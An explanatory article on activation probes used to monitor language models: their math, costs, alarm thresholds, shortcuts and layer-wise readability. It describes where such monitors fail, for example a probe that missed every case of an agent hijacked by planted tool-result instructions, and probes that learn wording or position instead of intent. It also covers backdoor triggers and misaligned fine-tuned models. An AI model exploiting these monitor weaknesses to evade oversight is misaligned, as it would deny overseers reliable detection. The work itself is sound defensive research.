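# Detecting concepts from a neural network's intermediate layers without running the whole network

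## Activations, probes and the ways to avoid a full run

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The last list becomes the output, which might be a label for an image or a prediction of the next word. The lists in between are called activations, or hidden states, and they often contain usable information about the input well before the last layer has run. A probe is a small classifier that uses one of these lists to estimate whether some concept is present, such as a request for help with a cyberattack.

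AI companies now use probes to monitor their own models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the misuse probes that Google DeepMind runs in its Gemini models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, underneath a model that acts as a reviewer. Probes are attractive because they add little cost. A probe does a tiny amount of arithmetic on activations the model has already computed, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the bill, as Kramár and colleagues point out.

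### From text to activations

Today's language models use a design called the transformer. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a series of blocks, called layers, that have the same structure but different weights. Depth is the number of layers that have run so far.

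Inside a block, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then processes every vector separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

A block adds to the vector it receives and does not start afresh. If $h_\ell$ is one token's activation after layer $\ell$, then

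$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention step and $m_\ell$ that of the feed-forward step. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It has become the standard place to attach a probe, according to Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, a description of open-source software for running probes inside live models. Two things follow from the addition. Whatever layer 5 wrote is still in the sum at layer 20 unless some later layer has cancelled it, and the vector keeps the same length all the way up, so a researcher can fit the same kind of probe at any depth.

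The experiments in *Before the Choice* (2026) captured 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each at a single token in Google's Gemma 4 31B, about 333,000 numbers in all. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call such vectors "opaque to a human reader", so anyone who wants a yes or no answer from them has to train something to extract it.

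A forward pass is one run through the layers, from first to last. A final step then turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because each pass predicts only the next token, a chatbot's answer takes many passes, in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, though serving software may split a very long prompt into chunks. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through every layer, so a 300-token answer takes roughly 300 passes.

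By the end of prefill, the vector at the last prompt token can contain information from the entire prompt. A probe on that vector can classify the request before the model generates any of its reply.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe, and still a common one, computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far $h$ lies along it. On Gemma's vectors, such a probe would have 5,377 adjustable numbers,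 compared with about 31 billion in the underlying network, called the backbone. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies this formula at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to follow suppressed concepts through the network.

Training needs examples with labels, $y = 1$ where the concept is present and $y = 0$ where it is absent. The researcher runs each example through the backbone, saves the activation at the chosen layer, and then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the total of

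$$-\,y \log(\text{score}) - (1-y)\log(1-\text{score})$$

as small as possible. This quantity, the cross-entropy, is close to zero for a confident correct score and grows without limit as a wrong score becomes more confident. The backbone stays frozen throughout: its weights do not change, so the model gives the same answers as it did before anyone attached a probe. (A real input has many tokens and hence many activations. The researcher can pick one token or average over all of them, among other options.)

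Training a probe takes little compute once the activations have been collected. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes for Anthropic on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to get information about building bioweapons, and half were harmless. Khatri trained a toxicity probe for each of five layers of GPT-2 on 1,400 online comments. A run took about four minutes on a laptop, and collecting the activations took up nearly all of that time.

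Probes can be more elaborate than this, but shallow ones make results easier to interpret. Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that a sufficiently powerful probe may do well because it can learn the task itself, in which case the result reveals little about the network. This matters most to people who use probes to study networks. An operator who only wants a detector can use a more powerful probe, as long as it takes little compute.

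Probes were originally meant for studying networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) probed a small network that classified handwritten digits from MNIST and two large ones, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, that classified photographs. At each layer $k$ they fitted a classifier $\text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, which extends the formula above from two classes to many, and measured how well it recovered the classes that the whole network had learned to distinguish. They compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once, and they made sure that the probes didn't influence the model. They also noted that a probe can be trained on labels other than the network's own.

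Later researchers fitted probes to properties that the network has no output for, such as whether a statement is true or whether a model with a hidden trigger is about to misbehave. Developers then turned probes from a diagnostic tool into a monitor by setting a threshold on the score and running them on users' traffic.

### Reuse, truncation and halting

A probe at layer 16 of a 40-layer network produces its result after 40% of the forward pass. Whether this saves the other 60% depends on what the network is used for, and discussions of low-compute detection tend to conflate three different arrangements.

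Safety monitoring usually reuses activations from a run that happens anyway. The model has to run to the end to answer the user, and the probe reads activations computed along the way. Kramár and colleagues run their probe on a single forward pass of Gemini and compare the score with a threshold; a score above it can trigger a countermeasure in place of the normal answer. The saving comes from not running a guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, since every layer of the monitored model still runs. Cunningham and colleagues put the added cost of one such guard arrangement, Claude 3.5 Haiku filtering for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 25% of the main model's own. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report very large savings over language-model monitors in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, and they also attribute the savings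 to reusing activations.

A truncated model is a network with the layers above the probe removed. It can't generate text, so its only output is the probe's score. Every input, harmless or harmful, requires the same fraction of a forward pass, about 40% in the example above. This suits an operator who only wants labels, for example to sort an archive of documents. It is wasteful for someone who already runs the same model to answer users, because the truncated copy would repeat computation that the probe could reuse from the full run. A variant called early exit lets the stopping depth vary between inputs.

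Halting means stopping a running model when the probe fires. Khatri's software can do this with an "inline" probe, which runs as part of generation and can abort the request. In its other mode, an "asynchronous" probe runs separately and only observes, so a slow probe loses data instead of delaying the user. In a demonstration, Khatri attached a toxicity probe at layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2 and entered an insult. The probe scored it 0.991 during prefill, and generation stopped after a line break, the first of the 20 tokens allowed.

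The network had to run its top layers to produce even that single line break. The abort only set a flag, which the software checked after the forward pass had finished. The delay is a little longer in vLLM, a widely used engine for serving language models, because it schedules a whole step for many users' requests together before it checks for aborts. Khatri therefore advises expecting at least one extra token, and a few more under heavy load.

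| Arrangement | What runs on a harmless input | What runs on a flagged input | What the operator saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Every layer, for prompt and answer | Every layer for the prompt; the answer depends on the operator's policy | A separate guard model |
| Truncated model | The layers up to the probe | The layers up to the probe | The upper layers and all decoding |
| Halting | Every layer, for prompt and answer | Every layer for the prompt and the first token or so | The rest of the flagged answer |

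Only the truncated model (with early exit as its flexible version) avoids full inference in the strict sense. The reason to halt a model is to prevent harmful text. Halting also skips most of the decoding, but only on flagged inputs, which are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and all requests are about equally long, stopping every harmful one at the first token saves at most 0.01% of the computation.

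### Scores, alarms and rare harms

The operator picks a threshold and raises an alarm when the score exceeds it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that set off an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that do not. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate, though either may stay the same.

For a monitor on general traffic, the false positive rate is the one to watch, because harmless inputs outnumber harmful ones so heavily. (Cunningham and colleagues treat the harmful share as negligible when they work out running costs.) Suppose again that 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 80% of the harmful inputs with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million inputs, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 80 of them. Of the 999,900 harmless ones it flags about 1,000. The share of alarms that are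 right is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 1{,}000} \approx 7\%.$$

Catching more of the harmful inputs hardly makes the alarms more reliable. A detector that caught all 100 at the same false positive rate would be right in 9% of its alarms. For a detector that catches 80% to be right in half of its alarms, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.008%, less than a tenth of the current rate.

Deployed systems operate in this region. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a system with a probe as its first stage refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. With the harmful share and catch rate assumed above, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would still produce about six false alarms for every correct one. The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. The probe in Anthropic's system can flag more than 0.05% of harmless queries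 because a flagged exchange goes to a stronger classifier instead of being refused immediately.

Research papers often report something else, the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it has a second meaning that is easier to hold on to. If $S^+$ is the score of a random harmful input and $S^-$ that of a random harmless one, then, as Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it,

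$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

Suppose three harmful inputs have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a harmful input with a harmless one, and the harmful input scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

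AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so it is useful for comparing probes but a poor guide to how they behave as alarms. False positive rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the curve's horizontal axis, so a probe could catch nothing at those rates and lose at most 0.001 of its AUROC. Cunningham and colleagues therefore space the axis logarithmically between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, which gives the lower rates in that range more weight in the area.

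Gao tested a probe on an AI agent built on the model Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the agent's software tools returned results containing planted instructions meant to hijack it. The probe read the agent's activations right after the agent took in such a result and predicted whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold fixed beforehand to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did carry out the goal. Gao considers the test thinly supported because it fell short of a preset minimum of 40 such cases. On a benchmark of high-stakes prompts, a monitor combining activations with the visible text did better. Its AUROC was 0.957, and it caught 64% of cases at its 5% false-alarm setting.

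Verifying a low false positive rate also takes many harmless cases. Under a standard bound that Gao applies, an operator needs at least $\log\delta / \log(1-\alpha)$ independent harmless cases to certify with confidence $1-\delta$ that a threshold keeps the false positive rate below $\alpha$. At 95% confidence, that is 59 cases for a 5% rate and about 3,000 for the 0.1% rate in the example above. The cases also have to resemble the traffic that the monitor will run on.

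## What a probe's accuracy at one layer shows

Suppose a linear probe for harmful requests gets 70% of cases right at layer 5 of a model and 95% at layer 20. The information about harm that the probe uses at layer 20 must already have been present at layer 5, despite the probe's lower accuracy there. The network computes layer 20 from layer 5 by fixed arithmetic, and arithmetic on a list of numbers can't add facts about the input that the list lacked.

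### Present and readable

Information theory makes the point exact. Let $Y$ be the label and $X$ the activations. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at $X$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a label that is "harmful" half the time, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

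and by the data-processing inequality no function $t$ can increase it:

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

The activations of all tokens at a later layer, taken together, are a function of those at an earlier layer, so they contain at most as much information about the input. But a single token's vector can gain information with depth, because attention brings it in from other tokens. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) probed the last token's vector before any layer had run. Accuracy was close to chance, as expected, because that vector encodes only one token.

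Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) apply the inequality to BERT, an early transformer from Google, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assume only that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations. In principle, someone could then recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar, or anything else, as the sentence does. By this measure, BERT adds no information to the raw text, and there seems to be little point in probing it.

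The trouble is that mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. Someone who could break any cipher would learn as much from it as from the plain text, but everyone else would learn next to nothing. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ the lowest it can reach without seeing $X$. The usable information is

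$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, it is how much the best linear probe improves on always guessing the base rate. Computation can increase usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and a layer of a neural network can too.

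A small example shows how. An agent handles payments for a user. Let $a = +1$ if the user asked for a payment and $-1$ if not, and let $b = +1$ if the agent made a payment and $-1$ if not. The concept to detect is that the agent departed from its instructions, which is true when $a$ and $b$ differ. (Logicians call this function exclusive or, XOR for short.)

| $a$: payment requested | $b$: payment made | Departed from instructions? | $ab$ |
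|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | No | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | Yes | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | Yes | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | +1 |

A linear probe raises an alarm when $w_1 a + w_2 b + c > 0$. To get both "yes" rows right, it needs $w_1 - w_2 + c > 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + c > 0$. Adding these gives $c > 0$. To get both "no" rows right, it needs $w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + c \le 0$, which add up to $c \le 0$. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, so it can get at most three of the four rows right. A probe with $w_1 = w_2 = -1$ and $c = 1$ gets three right, and its only error is a false alarm when nobody asked for a payment and the agent made none.

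Training by cross-entropy does even worse if the four cases are equally common. The loss is lowest when all three numbers are zero, so the probe outputs 0.5 for every row. The usable information for a linear probe is therefore 0 bits, even though $a$ and $b$ together determine the label.

Suppose the next layer computes the product $ab$ and writes it into the activation. A probe with a negative weight on the product and zero weight on everything else gets all four rows right. Usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1, although mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

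A stronger probe, such as a quadratic one, would not have needed the extra layer, because it can multiply activations together to form $ab$ itself. Lee and Kondor found something similar in Pythia, a family of open language models. On a task about agreement between tokens, a probe built on the product of two linear readings beat a linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC, depending on model size. The claim that a concept is readable at layer 12 is therefore incomplete without the kind of probe used.

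### Control tasks and the size of the probe

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test of how much of a probe's high accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, because the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

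| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the 1,000-unit probe could learn arbitrary word labels almost as well as it learned English grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was then the usual way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

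Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and that the probe relies on it there. A half-point difference in accuracy between layers is therefore poor evidence that the network represents a concept better at one of them.

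Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. They advise using the best probe available, because any probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They see no difference between learning the task and reading it from the representation. They also object to the control task because its ideal solution is a lookup table, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation when knowing a language involves so much of it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity conflicts with other results. The paper's own probe scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way.

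Much of this dispute arises because researchers are measuring different things. Pimentel and colleagues estimate what information is present, and their theorem gives the answer in advance. They concede that a representation can make information easier to extract, and they call on researchers to define that ease properly. Usable information is one definition, and it requires fixing the family of probes first. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another. It scores a probe by how compactly the labels can be transmitted using it, so a probe that takes more effort to fit gets a worse score.

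An operator who only wants a detector doesn't need to settle this dispute, but the probe must stay accurate on new traffic, and random labels don't test that.

### Shortcuts

A probe can have high selectivity even if it relies on a shortcut. Suppose that the harmful examples in a dataset often contain the word "bomb" and the harmless ones never do. A probe can score well by detecting the word. Replacing the labels with random ones breaks the link between word and label, so control accuracy falls sharply and selectivity is high. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

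Abdelwahab and colleagues found that vocabulary alone was enough for most of a probe's accuracy, at least in short texts, even though they had prepared their examples carefully. They had a language model write pairs of examples on a shared template, one with a concept such as ambition and one without. One pair was "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this", each with a few words about the speaker. With random labels or random inputs, accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer. Yet a probe on the averaged word vectors of Llama 3 8B, before any layer had run, detected ambition with 87% accuracy. Probes on the last token reached 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. In stories of 32 sentences, the last-token probe tracked where ambition appeared, but the running average did not.

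A probe should at least beat a classifier that sees only the words. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that many published detectors of malicious prompts would barely do so. Probes of the published kind were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they came from, but a simple word-counting method usually exceeded 95%. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make the malicious prompts harmless without changing their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o also reworded them to remove the original phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

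This is strong evidence against those probes but weaker evidence about the activations. The harmless half of the training data consisted of everyday instructions, so training did not require the probes to learn more than a difference in wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words, such as the safe "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe "How can I kill a person?" On types of prompt held out from training, these probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, so they picked up something beyond the wording. On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 across four models, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that only sound harmful.

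Shortcuts don't have to involve words. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that detect instructions planted in the data an agent reads. The usual test takes its negative examples from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for the lengths of the texts. Without using the model or the words, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

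Held-out data from the same source can't expose such a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in a run without the planted text, and with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. A probe with the usual training flagged 59% of the twins and 95% of the notices. After they added examples of both kinds to the training data, the same type of probe flagged 17% of the twins and 11% of the notices, and it still caught 96% of attacks written as plain text. Both versions had scored near 1.00 on the conventional test. In applications missing from the training data, the improved probe also raised few false alarms, but it caught only 58% of the plain-text attacks at the default threshold.

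Lie detectors have the same weakness. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truth probes failed even on negated statements. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which truth conflicts with something it usually accompanies. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but obeys it. In others, truth conflicts with what the model is likely to write or with what a character it is playing believes. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests.

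A control task can also test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe might have learned only position. Control probes were therefore trained on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5 7B.

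### Readable but unused

Even when a probe doesn't rely on shortcuts, its accuracy shows only that the information is available to the probe, and the model may not use it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) probed four models for the type of thinking a question requires, on a six-level scale from recalling a fact to creating something new. The probes were about 90% accurate, compared with 73% for a classifier based on word counts and 17% for chance.

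To test whether a model used this information, Raimondi and Gabbrielli added the direction for the highest level to its activations as it ran. The probe's estimate rose by 1 to 1.5 levels, but this was almost guaranteed because the probe measures that direction, and they acknowledge that the rise doesn't establish a causal role. The generated text is better evidence, but the results were mixed. When they added a moderate amount at an early layer, one continuation changed from listing differences between graphs to interpreting the data. Adding the direction at layer 20 produced text that repeated words and made little sense.

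Whether this gap matters depends on what the monitor is for. A probe can detect harmful intent in a request whether or not the model acts on that intent. Predicting what the model will do next is harder, because the concept the probe detects must also be connected to the model's behaviour.

A model can also contain a distinction that its answer doesn't express, which is useful for detection. The best-controlled demonstration is in *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), which uses 180 pairs of agent transcripts from TraceSafe, a benchmark of unsafe tool use. Within each pair, the messages and the agent's final action are byte-for-byte identical. The transcripts differ only in the schema of the tool the agent calls, which describes the inputs the tool takes. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter for a user. The safe schema names the inputs "username" and "password" and explains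 both. The unsafe schema names them "u" and "p" and explains neither, so it doesn't indicate which input is the password.

Jiao and Anderson measured how often the unsafe transcript in a pair got the higher score, where chance is 50%. They first scored transcripts by the difference between a guard model's output scores for "unsafe" and "safe", and all three guard models they tested were at chance or below. They then subtracted the average activation of the safe transcripts from that of the unsafe ones at each layer, leaving out the pairs to be scored, and scored those pairs by their position along the resulting direction. At the best layers, this ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guard models and 98% in general-purpose models.

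The direction might have responded to a vague schema anywhere in the transcript. To check this, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, matched for schema length and position in the list. In Qwen3-4B, rank accuracy was 0.981 on the original pairs and 0.544, close to chance, when the unused tool was edited. This pattern would be hard to reproduce by counting words, because the signal depends on whether the agent called the tool with the vague schema. The XOR example has a similar structure.

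The rank accuracy of 0.98 comes from comparing the two members of a pair, which are nearly identical. A monitor has to apply one threshold to unrelated transcripts, so the figure does not mean that it would catch 98% of unsafe actions. The label is also TraceSafe's convention, and nobody reran the agents to see whether the vague schema caused any harm. Two of the guards, Qwen3Guard and LlamaGuard3, are content moderators, and their developers may not have meant "unsafe" to cover poor documentation. The third, AgentDoG, specialises in agent transcripts but did no better.

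The geometry helps to explain the result. A guard's verdict is itself a linear reading of the last layer, with weights

$$w_{\text{out}} = w_{\text{unsafe}} - w_{\text{safe}},$$

where each term is the weight vector that the model uses to score that word as its next output. In all three guards this direction lined up with the one for openly harmful content far better than a random direction would. Its alignment with the direction for unsafe tool use was close to the random level, so a shift along that direction hardly moves the verdict.

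A probe can be more accurate than the full model's answer. A linear probe on the last layer could copy $w_{\text{out}}$ exactly, and with enough labelled examples it can find better weights for the task. The model computes its answer from its activations, so by the data-processing inequality the answer can't contain more information about the input than the activations do. Jiao and Anderson built their guard, TACIT, on this basis.

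A probe still needs training examples of the kind of risk it is meant to detect. Jiao and Anderson found that the directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were nearly perpendicular in most layers of two general-purpose models. In the guard models, a direction fitted to one of these risks ranked pairs of the other less accurately, so a probe trained only on harmful requests is likely to be weak at detecting unsafe tool calls.

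## How readability changes with depth

Researchers use a layer sweep to find the layers where a concept is readable. They run every labelled example through the backbone once, save the activation at each layer, and train a separate probe on each layer's activations. All the probes have the same form and use the same training examples and held-out test set, so only the depth differs. A plot of the results against depth is called the concept's depth profile.

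A sweep across layers needs no more runs of the backbone than a single probe does, because each run goes through every layer anyway, but it does need more storage. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers, so storing the activations of one token per example at every layer takes about 6.6 gigabytes for 10,000 examples, at two bytes per number.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli did a sweep for their probes of six levels of thinking. They divided 1,128 questions into six parts, trained on five and tested on the sixth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. If $A_\ell$ is the accuracy at layer $\ell$, they define the onset of the concept as

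$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : A_\ell \ge 0.90\}.$$

Accuracy first reached the 90% threshold at layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 of 32 in both Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model with the same architecture, and layer 11 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B. It stayed roughly level in later layers. The 90% threshold is a convention, and word counts alone reach 73%, so most of the rise to 90% doesn't require a network.

### The usual shape

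In the earliest layer-by-layer studies, such as Alain and Bengio's work on image networks, the classes became easier to separate at each successive layer. This is unsurprising, because the last layer of such a network is a linear classifier, and training adjusts the earlier layers to make the classes easier for it to separate. Training puts no such pressure on the network to separate a concept that it has no output for.

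*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that linguistic information becomes readable across BERT's layers in roughly the order that older language software computed it: parts of speech, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over many. *Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of many models on 32 tasks that use activations as a summary of a text, and found that the middle layers often did better than the last one.

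In large language models, probe accuracy tends to rise over the early layers and then plateau for many layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that identifies prompts on which a 70-billion-parameter model's responses derail. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

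Probe performance sometimes also dips near the output. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examines models that misbehaved because of fine-tuning. Probes for harmful behaviour performed best around layers 32 to 48 and slightly worse in the last layers. Probes for the models' self-assessments had an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards, with almost no variation.

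The common explanation is that early layers work out what the words mean in context, middle layers represent what the text is about, and late layers turn this into a prediction of the next token. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. The reply may begin with "I" whether the model refuses or complies, so the last layers can predict the first token with little information about which it will do. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, give a similar reason for reading activations at mid-to-late depth. They expect safety-related features to have emerged by then, but the representation not to have narrowed toward the output vocabulary yet.

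A dip in readability near the last layers is weak evidence for this account, since it could have other causes. These dips also tend to be small, perhaps because a late layer can remove information from the residual stream only by cancelling it.

This account predicts that, in a sweep across layers, the readability of a concept about the input should level off in the middle of the network, while a concept about what the model is about to write should stay readable up to the last layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports five sweeps on one model, Qwen3-1.7B, and two of them fit the prediction well. The probe for the model's training cutoff, a property of the question, became accurate early and stayed accurate. The probe that distinguished refusals from wrong answers kept improving and peaked in the last block, with an AUROC of 0.944.

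Correctness fits this pattern less well, because it concerns the model's answer but its probe peaked in the middle of the network. However, on questions from before the training cutoff, a baseline that used only features of the prompt accounted for most of the probe's advantage. On obscure questions, the layers within one standard deviation of the peak covered nearly the whole network, so there was no meaningful peak.

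### Comparing concepts

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) comes close to giving each concept its own depth, which would let an operator look up where to attach a probe for "toxicity", for example. The paper follows the probe score $S_\ell = \theta \cdot h_\ell$ through the network, where $\theta$ is the direction for a concept. It defines the belief point as the layer at which the average score of positive examples rises most in a single step.

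The belief point for toxicity was late in both Gemma-2-2B (layer 22 of 26) and Llama-3.2-1B (layer 14 of 16). The belief point for truthfulness varied more, from layer 14 in Gemma to layer 1 in Llama. Sentiment also consolidated late in Gemma. Gemma's score for reasoning, which distinguished questions that need several steps from simple recall, fell below its starting value between layers 6 and 14 before recovering.

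The score can also rise without any rise in accuracy. If a layer doubled the length of every activation, $S_\ell$ would double for every example, but a probe trained at that layer could classify exactly as well as before. Activations usually get longer with depth, because each block adds to the sum, so their growing length may explain part of a steep late rise in the score. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's second measure, the distance between the average activations of neighbouring levels, has the same weakness. In Llama, these distances kept growing with depth long after accuracy had levelled off.

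AUROC doesn't depend on scale, and it differs much less between concepts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) covers truthfulness, sentiment and a set of factual questions called PopQA in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. For every combination of model and concept, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three eighths of the depth upward. A probe for truthfulness or sentiment would therefore work nearly as well anywhere in that range as at the best layer. This is compatible with Palit and colleagues' result, since a concept can already be readable when its score makes its largest jump.

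Other summaries of a profile can look more informative than they are. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed three models for relations between words, such as "happy" and "sad" for opposites. They kept the words in the test set out of the training set and located each relation by its centre of mass,

$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}.$$

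The accuracy-weighted mean depth, on a scale from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last, was near 0.5 for every relation and model. The paper interprets this as a signal centred in the middle layers, but a completely flat profile also gives 0.5, and one that climbs steadily from 50% to 70% accuracy gives only 0.53. The measure would hardly have changed whatever the profile looked like. The confidence intervals for the peak layer are more useful. They were wide, and the order of the peaks was inconsistent between relations and models.

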